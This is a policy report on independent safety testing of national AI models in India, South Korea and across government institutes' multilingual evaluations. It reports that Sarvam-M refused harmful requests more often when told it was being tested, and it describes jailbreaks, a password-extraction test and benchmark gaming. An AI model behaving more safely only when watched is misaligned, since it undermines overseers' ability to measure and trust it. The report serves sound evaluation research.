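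The government has considered going further. On 8 October 2026 the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within 30 days. It would cover safety and restricting harm, among other subjects (Aryan's *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (2026)). Two months later the ministry still had not released the paper, and it blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026)).

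Individual regulators may act first. On 30 October, the telecoms regulator published draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in its sector (Rai, 2026, *TRAI & AI*). A state government doesn't need to wait for regulators. It can make an audit a condition of its own contract with the developer, name the languages the auditor must test, and require a public summary of the results.

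## Who has tested Sarvam's models in India

Sarvam released its two current models, Sarvam-30B and Sarvam-105B, in early 2026, and anyone can download the weights. A search of Sarvam's launch post, research papers, public datasets and the Indian press found no substantial independent safety audit of either. Outsiders have done more work on Sarvam-M, a 2025 model that Sarvam made by further training a Mistral model. Sarvam trained the two newer models from scratch, so results for Sarvam-M are weak evidence about them.

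### Sarvam's own results

Sarvam AI's launch post, *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, compares the models with competitors on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and tool use. It describes the safety training but gives no safety score. Sarvam collected examples of standard and India-specific risks, used software to find prompts that defeated the safeguards, and trained the models on safe answers to those prompts. It also has an internal document on how the models should behave. This work probably gave Sarvam some idea of how often the safeguards fail, but the company hasn't published a figure.

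Sarvam built its own test of Indian languages from 110 English prompts about everyday matters, science, mathematics and coding. It translated them into 22 languages and wrote each translation in both the native script and the Latin letters that people often use in messages, for a total of 4,840 prompts. Google's Gemini 3 rated Sarvam-105B's answers above those of other models in about 90 percent of comparisons. It judged fluency, use of the right language, usefulness and length, but not safety.

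*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that none of the Indian-language benchmarks was in broad use among Indian developers. IndicParam, an outside test of language understanding, covers Sarvam-30B, but some of its authors are affiliated with BharatGen, a developer in the same government funding programme as Sarvam.

### Independent tests of ability

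In *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave the models 18 and 12 points, respectively, on its general index, up from 8 for Sarvam-M. An open OpenAI model similar in size to Sarvam-105B scored 33.

The more worrying result for a public service comes from a test of factual knowledge, in which a model scores below zero if it gives more wrong answers than right ones. Sarvam-105B scored −60 and Sarvam-30B −72, largely because they answered many questions instead of declining when they lacked the knowledge. This matters for a public service because a pensions assistant that guesses can do more harm than one that refers people to the local office.

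Artificial Analysis launched a separate Safety Index on 1 December 2026. It measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Buyers would need to check whether it includes Sarvam's models.

### A safety benchmark for the current models

The only safety scores found for Sarvam-30B and Sarvam-105B come from a public dataset of 212 prompts about Indian life, on subjects such as caste, healthcare and WhatsApp rumours. The dataset's creators also wrote the software that graded the answers. It scores each answer out of 10 on eight qualities, including safety, privacy and fairness, and the overall score is the plain average. Both models scored 7.43 overall, against 7.24 for Sarvam-M. On safety alone they scored 8.70 and 8.72, against 8.20 for Sarvam-M.

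These scores aren't reliable enough to guide a purchase. One automated grader produced them all, nobody compared its grades with a person's, and most of the prompts are in English. The published results cover only Sarvam's models, so readers can't easily tell whether 7.43 is a good score.

Some individual grades are also odd. One prompt asked for regional slurs meaning "untouchable", which a model should refuse according to the dataset's notes. Sarvam-105B offered a list and got 8 out of 10 for safety, while Sarvam-30B refused and got no score. Sarvam-105B also got no score when it refused to translate a sentence telling wives to obey their husbands. The averages leave out 22 of the 636 answers. If many of those were refusals, the averages exclude some of the models' safest behaviour.

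The answers are public, which makes the dataset more useful than its scores. A person spending two minutes on each answer could regrade all of them in about 21 hours.

### Sarvam-M under test

The most careful safety test of a Sarvam model came from the Birla Institute of Technology and Science in Pilani. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) gave Sarvam-M and three other open models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indian languages: Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. They tested every request with five different introductions. The plainest described the model only as a helpful assistant, while the most explicit added that a red team was scoring it in a formal safety evaluation. Google's Gemma 4 classified each answer as a refusal or not, without being told which model or introduction had produced it.

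Averaging their results over the five Indian languages gives these refusal rates:

| Model | Harmful requests, no mention of a test | Harmful requests, told of a test | Harmless requests, no mention of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 83% | 92% | 7% |
| Sarvam-M | 79% | 90% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69% | 87% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 88% | 5% |

Sarvam-M did fairly well, refusing 77 to 80 percent of harmful requests in each Indian language and 82 percent in English, whereas Qwen3-32B dropped from 81 percent in English to 64 percent in Kannada. But Sarvam-M complied with about one harmful request in five when the prompt didn't mention a test and about one in ten when it did, so an auditor whose prompts looked like a test could underestimate its compliance rate by half.

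Few auditors would announce themselves so openly. A milder introduction, which said only that a safety team reviewed the logs, raised Sarvam-M's refusals in the Indian languages to 85 percent. The explicit introduction also roughly doubled Sarvam-M's refusals of harmless requests, so the model seems to have become more cautious in general.

Native speakers checked 320 of the judge's decisions in each Indian language. They agreed with at least 92 percent of the decisions in four languages but only 79 percent in Telugu. In every Telugu disagreement, the judge had counted a refusal where the speaker thought the model had complied, so the true Telugu refusal rates are probably lower. Each language had only one reviewer, who could see the judge's decision.

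*IndicSafeEval* (2026) also tested Sarvam-M, using jailbreaks that rely on persuasion in Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Punjabi.

### Payment fraud and identity numbers

A fraudster might ask a model to write a message telling people to enter their PIN to receive a refund through UPI, India's instant payment system. The message is a scam because UPI requires a PIN to send money but not to receive it. Translating an American question about credit-card fraud into Hindi won't test whether the model recognises this scam.

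The researcher Aneja (2026) writes in *An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty* that translated English tests don't capture how people speak or write prompts. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a set of safety prompts in 12 languages, native speakers translated the prompts for intent rather than literal wording. This helps with the phrasing, but the subjects still depend on who wrote the originals. For example, a widely used American test of social bias covers nine categories and leaves out caste.

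AI4Bharat, a research lab at IIT Madras, is developing tests based on Indian situations. They cover scams involving UPI and one-time passwords, suspicious requests for Aadhaar details, and ordinary questions about licences and government schemes. Shaastra's *Marking benchmarks* (2026) reported in June that the lab would release the tests soon.

*Inspect India Evals* (2026) tested whether Sarvam-M refuses harmful questions and answers legitimate ones. For example, a model should refuse to explain how to trick Aadhaar's verification but should explain how to enrol, because people are entitled to that information. Sarvam-M handled all five sampled questions correctly, while a small DeepSeek model handled one correctly.

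Five questions are far too few, because a model that passes all five could still fail 45 percent of the time, by the calculation used earlier for 300 clean answers. The paper calls its results preliminary and recommends at least 50 questions per task. It also reports the main index inconsistently, with Sarvam-M and Google's Gemma 2 tied at 80 percent in the abstract but scoring 77 and 83 in the results.

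It is unclear who wrote the paper. The byline gives only India's electronics ministry, with no individual authors, but the code is in an online account that isn't in the ministry's name. If the ministry did write it, the office that funds Sarvam published a test in which Sarvam-M had the best overall average. A buyer should confirm who wrote the paper before relying on it as a government test.

### AI4Bharat's ties to Sarvam

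Sarvam's founders, Pratyush Kumar and Vivek Raghavan, came from AI4Bharat. Kumar wrote a 2024 paper on Indian-language datasets with Mohammed Safi Ur Rahman Khan, who now works on the lab's safety tests. Sarvam is also developing a research park with IIT Madras and the government of Tamil Nadu.

AI4Bharat could still count as a third party under ISO/IEC's definition, but its researchers might find it awkward to publish a damaging result about a former colleague's company, especially one that works with their university.

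Overlap between training and test data could also distort the results. Garg and colleagues took their harmful requests from a public AI4Bharat collection, which the 2024 paper presents as training data. If Sarvam trained Sarvam-M on that collection, the model may have refused partly because it had seen the requests before. There is no evidence that Sarvam did so, and the company could settle the question by disclosing which safety data it used for training.

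Excluding AI4Bharat from testing would waste expertise that few other groups have. AI4Bharat could write the questions, keep some secret, and let people with no ties to Sarvam run the test and grade the answers. Garg and colleagues' study already comes close to this, except that the requests it used were public.

### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

A public institute could run such tests regularly. The government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025 as a "hub-and-spoke" network, in which universities and other partners share the work. The institute did not produce any of the tests of Sarvam's models described here.

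The institute could test Sarvam's open weights without permission, but it would need the company's cooperation to see its document on model behaviour, safety training data and red-teaming results.

In October 2026, commentators still wrote as if India had no such institute. The Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) warned that if India waits, others will decide what AI safety means for developing countries. An American bias test that omits caste shows how that could happen.

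Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reported that break-ins by AI agents earlier in the year had also revived a debate about independent testing and binding rules. In *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, Ravindran and Joshi (2026) called for independent checks and for rules that give different users different levels of access. Ravindran had chaired the committee that drafted the government's voluntary guidelines.

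The government's guidelines still favour voluntary measures, although ministers have acknowledged the dangers. In September, Chatterjee (2026) reported in *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents* that the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, had warned that AI could enable fraud, cyberattacks and manipulation. The electronics ministry's overdue consultation paper may show whether the ministry intends to make testing compulsory.

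One objection to a larger institute is that it would compete for the few people who can already do this work. Grants to universities might produce results sooner, since the team in Pilani collected nearly 48,000 answers without a national institute. But a public body with the right legal authority could access the Aadhaar authority's secure servers and study real fraud cases, which a university team normally can't do.

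### What grants and contracts could require

The government can already set conditions for Sarvam because it funds the company and buys from it. The Press Information Bureau's account of Sarvam's grant and state partnerships mentions no safety audit, although the agreements may require one. Aneja wants government purchasing rules to require independent evaluation, including evidence that a system works in Indian languages and is safe where people will use it. For high-stakes uses, she also wants monitoring after launch.

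Grant conditions are best for testing the model itself, because every later buyer can use the results. The funding programme could hold back part of the money until an outside tester has reported on each new model. It could also require Sarvam to show the tester its internal safety documents and let a summary be published.

Each contract could then cover a particular use. The Aadhaar authority wants Sarvam's system to raise fraud alerts while people enrol. If one enrolment in 1,000 were fraudulent, and the system flagged 90 percent of the fraudulent enrolments and 1 percent of the honest ones, then out of 100,000 enrolments it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 999. About 92 percent of the alerts would be false, even though a supplier could truthfully advertise that the system clears 99 percent of honest people.

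The contract should therefore limit the share of alerts that are false, with separate figures for each of the ten languages, and require an official to check an alert before it delays anyone. The Aadhaar authority would have to give testers past cases with known outcomes. Odisha's plans with Sarvam include AI for industrial safety, and its contract could require tests with Odia-speaking workers and the words they use for equipment and accidents.

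The funding programme and the Aadhaar authority both come under the electronics ministry, so neither is ideally placed to choose the tester. India's Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits government bodies and reports to Parliament, could appoint specialists and publish their findings.

These conditions will matter more if departments can no longer buy elsewhere. Officials quoted in Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models in critical sectors* (2026) said the government might ask critical departments to avoid foreign companies' frontier models completely. This is understandable, since the US restricted access to Anthropic's models in June. But a department with few permitted suppliers can't easily switch after a bad safety result, so the supplier has less reason to fix the problem.

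One official said some Indian models had reached up to 80 percent of the capacity of leading frontier models, but the article doesn't explain how anyone measured this. The government should publish the basis for that figure and independent safety results before it makes domestic models compulsory. It could also allow foreign open-weight models on its own servers, since another government can't switch off a copy that India has downloaded.

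## South Korea's government grades the models it pays for

South Korea's science ministry pays for the country's national models and grades them, and a team that does badly loses the ministry's support. India has not publicly attached any such test to Sarvam's grant. But safety has counted for only a small part of the Korean grade.

The contest, called the Independent AI Foundation Model project, began in August 2025 with five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI. The ministry gives them advanced chips and training data and lets them call themselves "K-AI" companies, according to *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026), a summary by the law firm Shin & Kim. The ministry planned to test the teams every six months and drop the weakest each time until two remained.

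Chips are the main support the teams receive. Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses ‘Fairness’ of Dokpamo Evaluation*, reports that each team received the equivalent of about 500 Nvidia B200 chips in late 2025 and 768 in early 2026. For the second half of 2026, the ministry planned to give each remaining team about 1,000, at a cost of 40 billion won per team.

### The first round, January 2026

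The ministry scored the five teams out of 100 in the first round. LG AI Research came first with 90.2, and the average was 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*.

| Part | Points | Who graded it | LG AI Research's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| National tests, including safety | 10 | National Information Society Agency, a state body | 9.2 |
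| 13 international benchmarks | 20 | Unclear | 14.4 |
| Comparison with a target model | 10 | Unclear | 10 |
| Expert review | 35 | Ten outside specialists | 31.6 |
| User ratings | 25 | 49 AI professionals, including start-up founders | 25 |

The experts read the teams' technical reports and training logs to judge their skill and originality. The users tried websites built on the models and rated their usefulness and cost.

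Only the agency's tests explicitly measured safety, and they also covered reliability, mathematics, reasoning and the understanding of long texts. The ministry hasn't published how the 10 points were split among these five subjects. The most a team could have lost for poor safety results must be less than 10 points, because the other four subjects also carried points. If all five counted equally, a model that failed every safety question would have lost two points.

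LG AI Research and SK Telecom tied for the best result on these tests, with 9.2 points out of 10 each. That score covers all five subjects, including safety, so neither can have lost more than 0.8 points on safety.

### Why Naver Cloud had to leave

The ministry had planned to drop one team in January but dropped two, NC AI and Naver Cloud. Naver Cloud's benchmark scores were high enough to pass, Digital Today reported, but the team had broken the independence rule.

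Naver's model used encoders, components that convert video and sound into numbers the rest of the model can process. Naver took them from an existing open model and kept their weights frozen, meaning it did not train them further. The licence allowed this, but the ministry's rules did not, because they required teams to start with freshly initialised weights and do the training themselves. At the briefing reproduced in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), vice-minister Ryu Je-myung said teams shouldn't free-ride on someone else's training.

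The ministry didn't suggest that the encoders made the model unsafe, and it didn't mention Naver's safety framework in its explanation. The framework scored only 10 percent on SaferAI's scorecard.

Settling the question took very little access, because Naver had disclosed the encoders in its own technical report. If it hadn't, someone with both sets of weights could have compared them, since frozen weights stay identical to the originals. Chatting with the model would probably have revealed nothing. The ministry also checked the other teams' reports and concluded that they had trained their own weights, although experts criticised how Upstage and SK Telecom had credited earlier work.

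Naver later explained that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed ones were a small part of the model. The evaluation was over by then. Naver accepted the decision and declined to reapply.

A model that broke the independence rule could not advance, however many points it scored. The ministry has announced no such minimum for safety, so a model that readily explained how to make a nerve agent could in principle have advanced by scoring well in mathematics.

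### The second round, August 2026

In February the ministry gave the vacant place to a team led by the start-up Motif Technologies, as The Korea Times' *National AI model project race heats up* reported. Four teams then competed for three places. The ministry brought in Artificial Analysis, the company that also tested Sarvam's models, and added a panel of ordinary citizens. Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*, gives every team's marks:

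| Part (maximum points) | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG AI Research | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis' index (25) | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| National tests, including safety (15) | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Ten outside experts (35) | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| 49 heads of AI start-ups (15) | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| 185 members of the public (10) | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
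| Total (100) | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

SK Telecom, Upstage and LG AI Research advanced. Motif had by far the best result on the international index but ranked last with the experts and both groups of users. Motif objected that people who know which company made a model may favour a famous name.

The index combines nine tests of skills such as coding, scientific reasoning and banking tasks (서, 2026, *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'*). One test penalises made-up facts, but none measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. The experts may have given some credit for safety, since the ministry praised LG AI Research's attention to safe and trustworthy AI. That credit can't have been large, because LG led Upstage by only 0.4 points in the expert review.

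The agency's tests now covered eight areas, including reliability, safety and "social safety". The weighting of the areas is again not public, so a lab could have lost at most 15 points by failing those three. If all eight counted equally, safety and social safety together would be worth 3.75 points. LG AI Research finished 3.2 points ahead of Motif, so it could have lost another three of those points and still gone through.

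Before the agency converted the results to a 15-point scale, Upstage led SK Telecom by 732.4 points to 728.7. After the conversion, SK Telecom was ahead, probably because some areas counted for more than others. Upstage was strong in mathematics, following instructions and reliability, and SK Telecom in general knowledge and Korean, so reliability may have been one of the areas that counted for less.

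Safety scores did not decide who was eliminated, since Motif would have had only 68.1 points and still come last even with full marks in all eight areas. The best and worst teams were 5 points apart in the user ratings and 0.7 apart in the agency's tests. A cautious developer could even lose points in the user ratings, because a model that declines a borderline request is less convenient than one that answers it.

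There was also a dispute over whether teams had trained their models to do well on particular benchmarks. AfterQuery, an American data company, had reportedly offered to help the contestants do this. The ministry replied that Artificial Analysis had found no sign of systematic memorisation. But Artificial Analysis sees only a model's answers, as an industry source told 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토*, so it cannot check what data a team used. The ministry's experts are better placed to find out because they can ask for training logs, as they did in January.

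### How the ministry released the scores

In January the ministry named the overall winner and the leaders in some categories but withheld the full ranking to avoid harming the companies. In August it at first published even less, but two days later, after complaints about secrecy in a publicly funded project, it named the leader in each category, according to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026). The full scores followed on 27 August, after Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed.

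Kim reports that LG AI Research did relatively well on safety but gives no safety score for any team. A hospital choosing between the three models therefore knows how 185 citizens rated them, but not how often each gave a dangerous answer.

### What the AI Safety Institute did

South Korea has had an AI Safety Institute since November 2024. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, listed the contest's safety evaluation among the institute's achievements in an interview with 김 (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*. A search found no public account of which entrants the institute tested, whether it had more than black-box access or what the results were. The published scoring doesn't name the institute as a grader in either round, so it's unclear whether its findings affected entrants' scores.

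The institute rarely publishes results for named models. In May 2026 it released a list of 42 Korean and foreign models it had tested since January 2025. The list gave the subjects of the tests but no detailed results. *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다* (이, 2026) reports that some people in the industry suspect the institute didn't want to expose the gap between the contest's models and those of the big foreign companies.

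The exception is Kanana, a model from Kakao, which wasn't one of the contest's teams. The science ministry announced that Kanana had beaten Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3 on various safety benchmarks (MLex, *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise*, 2025). Both competing models dated from 2024, so the comparison wasn't very demanding.

In June 2026 the director promised to publish as much as possible from then on, unless the company refuses, and said that the institute might hide some models' names on request. A developer can therefore keep a poor result private. This is understandable when a company volunteers for a test, but much harder to justify when it receives 40 billion won worth of computing power in half a year. The ministry could make consent to publication a condition of that support.

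The institute also has trouble getting access to models. Its director said that companies don't grant access just because the institute wants to evaluate a model, and that it would need diplomacy and new rules to secure access before release. The institute can't approve or block a release. It provides evidence, and the company and the government decide what to do.

Access should be less of a problem in the contest, because the ministry can attach conditions to the chips it supplies. It also wants the teams to open-source their work, and the institute can download any weights they publish.

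The institute is not very independent of the contest. It is part of ETRI, a research institute under the science ministry that competed as a member of the NC AI team until January. The institute's mission includes helping Korean AI companies compete and expand abroad, according to Korea AISI's *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI*. A frank report on SK Telecom's model could hurt its exports, even if it helped the model's users.

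Still, the institute would be the natural place to test these models in Korean, since its director pointed out that safety results can differ between English and Korean. It also takes part in joint tests with other countries' institutes.

### What the AI Basic Act adds

The AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, the same month the contest's first results came out. OECD's *인공지능안전연구소* summarises it as a national framework that merges 19 earlier bills. The Act provides for an AI safety institute and sets transparency, safety and accountability duties for high-risk and generative AI. The contest's models are generative, so their developers probably have some of these duties whether or not they stay in the contest.

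The Act doesn't seem to have given the government a way to inspect a model before release. In August, seven months after the Act took effect, South Korea still had no legal or institutional channel for such inspections, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). The ministry confirmed that the institute had never tested a model before release, and didn't answer when asked whether it would introduce such tests.

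Copying the American approach might not help. At a White House meeting that month, officials and AI companies discussed giving government testers up to 30 days with the most advanced closed models before release, and exempting open-weight models. A Korean scheme with the same exemption would not cover any contest entrant whose developer publishes the weights, even though such a release can't be undone.

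### A grader that needs its teams to succeed

The ministry has more power over the models it tests than most outside testers in Europe or India do. Mistral could dismiss the Estonian ranking, but Motif lost its place in the programme. The ministry has used this power against strong candidates, including Naver, one of the country's largest technology companies, and Motif, which had topped the international index.

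But the ministry also needs its chosen teams to succeed. According to 서, the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote in September that Korean AI had grown more than expected over the past year. Bae ran LG AI Research before becoming minister in 2025. There is no sign that this affected the scores, and LG AI Research fell from first place to third in August, but an outside grader wouldn't have the same connection.

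The ministry agrees on the criteria with the teams before each round. In August it defended the result by pointing out that none of the four teams had objected to the final criteria. This is a good answer to a team that complains of unfairness, but the teams' consent doesn't protect the people who will use the models. Those people had no part in the negotiations and might have wanted safety to count for more.

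A contest that ranks teams against one another will also always produce winners. The project's original goal was 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. Money Today calculated in *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) that this would have required more than 57 points on Artificial Analysis' index in August. The three teams that went through had 37, 35 and 31, but they kept their funding because each had a higher combined mark than Motif. If the ministry graded safety only by ranking, a dangerous model would look good as long as the other three were worse.

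A minimum safety score would prevent this. The ministry can enforce a minimum and replace a team that fails it, as it did when it applied the independence rule and filled Naver's place by the end of February. The test would have to include harmless requests as well as harmful ones, or a team could pass with a model that refused nearly everything. Someone outside the ministry should set the pass mark, because the ministry would be tempted to choose one that all its teams could reach.

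The ministry could introduce a minimum in the third round, due in February 2027, which will cut the three teams to two. In October, officials were still discussing the criteria with the teams, according to 안 (2026), *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*. Some of the teams want benchmarks to count for less, which is reasonable because a developer can easily train for a known test. But the agency's safety tests are part of the benchmark score, so giving benchmarks less weight could make safety count for even less unless the ministry protects its share.

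In August the ministry considered concentrating its support on a single developer because the Korean models were so far behind the best foreign ones. It has since decided to finish the contest and start a separate "Frontier AI" project, which aims to build a model nearly as good as China's best. The government would put in about 4.7 trillion won and expects private investors to match it. The government's share alone is more than 100 times the 40 billion won the ministry budgeted for each team's chips in the second half of 2026. The contest's models would be adapted for particular industries, according to the Electronic Times.

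The ministry hasn't decided how to choose the developer for the new project. Because the government will invest the money instead of granting it, the state-owned Korea Development Bank will review the finances first. The ministry could likewise require a safety review and write pre-release access for the testers into the investment agreement.

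## Government institutes test models together across languages

South Korea's AI Safety Institute answers to the ministry that funds the country's models, but it tests models with foreign institutes that don't depend on that ministry. They work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In early 2025 the network finished testing a Mistral model and a Google model in ten languages. It mainly wanted to improve its methods, and it didn't publish which model got which score.

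### A network without powers

The members set up the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They changed the name in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The network runs joint tests and writes guidance. It can't demand a model, delay a release or order a developer to fix a fault. The EU can do some of this under the AI Act, but not on the network's behalf.

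The latest list of the network's members, in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), includes neither India nor the UAE. Dias writes in *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* that Kenya is the only developing country in the network, although India and China both have institutes that could join. Dias mentions no such institute in the UAE.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guide for third-party evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). In it, the network tells evaluators to compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. The guide deals mostly with what models are able to do. It leaves out red teaming, tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way,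 so it doesn't cover the kind of test the network's members had run in ten languages.

### Two models in ten languages

The network began with a small pilot in November 2024, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one model to show that joint testing was possible (Singapore AISI, *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). Singapore's institute led the much larger multilingual exercise and ran the tests. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

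The full set had 699 prompts, taken from three existing collections:

- 251 jailbreaks, such as attempts to make the model reveal a password
- 148 requests that threatened someone's privacy
- 100 on breaches of intellectual property
- 100 on violent crime
- 100 on non-violent crime

The institutes translated the prompts into nine languages besides English, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the translations. The reported total of more than 6,000 new prompts is consistent with translating the full set into all nine languages, but Canada's institute translated only 148 prompts into Cantonese and 248 into Farsi. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People at the institutes then judged the same answers, and their judgment overrode the model's when they disagreed with it.

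Vij and colleagues name the models as Mistral Large and the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. They describe both as having 20 to 30 billion parameters, but the versions of Mistral Large available at the time had 123 billion. Either the description is wrong or the institutes tested a smaller Mistral model. A wrong description seems more likely, because Singapore's institute also names Mistral Large in an earlier summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. According to that summary, the network also tested Mistral Large's cybersecurity abilities.

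On average, people judged 85.1 percent of Model A's answers acceptable and 73.7 percent of Model B's. Most languages did slightly worse than English, and none fell more than about 10 to 15 percent behind it. Both models were weakest against jailbreaks. English did worst on privacy, where Model B scored about 14 percentage points lower in English than in its best language.

| Language (institute) | A notable result | Judge and human disagreed |
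|---|---|---|
| Japanese (Japan) | 64% of jailbreaks worked on one model, against 26% in English | 18.9% |
| Telugu (Canada) | One model gave over 75% of its answers in English | 15.0% |
| Mandarin (Australia) | Three types of jailbreak worked more than half the time | 10.6% |
| Farsi (Canada) | In 21 of 496 cases, only the English answer was acceptable | 8.9% |
| French (France) | Average score within about 1 point of English | 8.3% |
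| Korean (South Korea) | 98 jailbreaks worked only in Korean, 29 only in English | 6.7% |
| Cantonese (Canada) | One model answered half the prompts in English | 5% or less |
| Kiswahili (Kenya) | The two models differed by up to 31 points in a category | 5% or less |
| Malay (Singapore) | Answers drifted into Indonesian, English or even Japanese | 5% or less |

These results don't support a ranking of the languages. The Cantonese and Farsi tests left out the jailbreaks, which were the hardest prompts, and most results come from a single run. Some languages had only one reviewer. The Japanese team adds that reviewers could see which model had written an answer and how the judge had scored it, which may have swayed them.

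The institutes wanted a common way to test safety in many languages and to find out whether a model could do the judging. Vij and colleagues write that the test results were "not the primary focus". The published material mentions no reply from Mistral or Google. Readers can't tell which company made Model B, so neither has to explain a bad score, and buyers can't use the scores. Both models are also long out of date.

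### Why a safe answer in English may not be safe in Farsi

One prompt asked how to respond to a neighbour who was making unlicensed firearms. The English answer advised avoiding the neighbour and telling the authorities. The Farsi answer was similar in many ways but also suggested talking to the neighbour directly. The model judge passed the Farsi answer, even though following that suggestion could get someone shot.

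Translation problems sometimes caused results to differ between languages. An English prompt asked for help to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used "menyalin", which means "copy", so a model that helped with the Malay request hadn't failed the same test. The Telugu team worked from English translations of Japanese prompts, so any mistake in the English carried over. But translation and inconsistent grading explain only some of the differences. In more than 80 percent of cases where the English and non-English verdicts differed, the model had given a substantially different answer.

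Whether a response is harmful also depends on where the user lives. A prompt about reproducing T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* without permission is meant to test respect for copyright, but the poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. The Cantonese reviewer was applying Canadian law, under which helping the user was harmless. In India, AI4Bharat is writing tests from local situations for the same reason.

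Models may also refuse differently depending on the language. In Farsi they often explained the problem before declining, or suggested something legal without ever saying no, possibly because a blunt refusal is impolite. This can be safe, but when asked about denying girls an education, the models condemned the idea in English and only mildly disagreed in Farsi.

A model can pass a safety test because it doesn't understand the question. Some Telugu answers were so garbled that the reviewer marked them harmless. If the developer improved the model's Telugu, it might start giving clear answers to harmful requests, and its safety score would fall.

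### How a model judge misses harmful answers

In one French test, the model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It replied that it couldn't reveal the password but could remind the user that it wasn't "Delta012". The judge concluded that the model had kept the secret.

More often, the judge was fooled by a warning at the start of an answer that went on to give harmful advice. The Japanese team's figures show how much this matters. Each model answered 400 prompts from MLCommons:

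| | Unacceptable answers, according to people | Of these, missed by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 81 | 40 |
| The other model | 30 | 19 |

The judge missed 59 of 111 unacceptable answers, or 53 percent. At that miss rate, 300 clean answers would rule out only failure rates above about 2.1 percent, instead of the 1 percent calculated earlier for a perfect judge. The judge never rejected an answer that people had accepted, so in principle reviewers could skip the answers it rejected. That would save them little work, because it rejected only 52 of the 800.

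Judges can do much better in other languages. In French, the judge and the reviewers agreed 97 percent of the time on whether an answer was acceptable, and most of their disagreements were about what counted as a refusal. An auditor therefore needs to check the judge separately in each language, which would mean 22 checks for India's 22 constitutional languages.

### Comparing two models in Norwegian

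A Norwegian local authority that wants an assistant for residents can't look up which model is safest in Norwegian, because no accepted safety benchmark exists. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, and their partners built a tool called SimpleAudit for this situation. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) explains how it compares two models without an answer key.

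The tool uses three models. The target is the one under test. The auditor plays a user who tries to draw out bad behaviour over several turns, starting from a written scenario. The judge then reads the conversation and gives it a grade from 0, for the most severe failure, to 4. With N scenarios and a grade s for each, the overall score is

score = 100 × (sum of s) / 4N

The tool reports the share of zeros separately, because a good average can hide a few disastrous answers.

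Without correct answers to compare with, the researchers had to find other evidence that the scores meant something. They made three checks on a set of eight Norwegian scenarios:

- **The tool should notice a model that is known to be less safe.** The researchers compared ordinary models with copies whose tendency to refuse had been removed. If one run of each is picked at random, the ordinary model scores higher between 89 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the set-up.
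- **The score should depend mainly on the target.** Changing the target explained more of the variation than changing the auditor or the judge. On a scale from 0 to 1, their effects were 0.52, 0.28 and 0.25. (These shares overlap, so they don't add up to 1.)
- **Repeating the test should give a similar score.** For ordinary models, a single run was typically 8.3 points away from the ten-run average, while the average of nine runs was only 0.9 points away.

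The choice of auditor mattered more than the choice of judge when comparing models. An overly strict judge lowers both models' scores by a similar amount, so the gap between them changes little. A weak auditor finds few problems in either model, and a very strong one makes both fail so often that the difference disappears. Simula's *Testing AI safety when no benchmarks exist* calls this a "Goldilocks problem".

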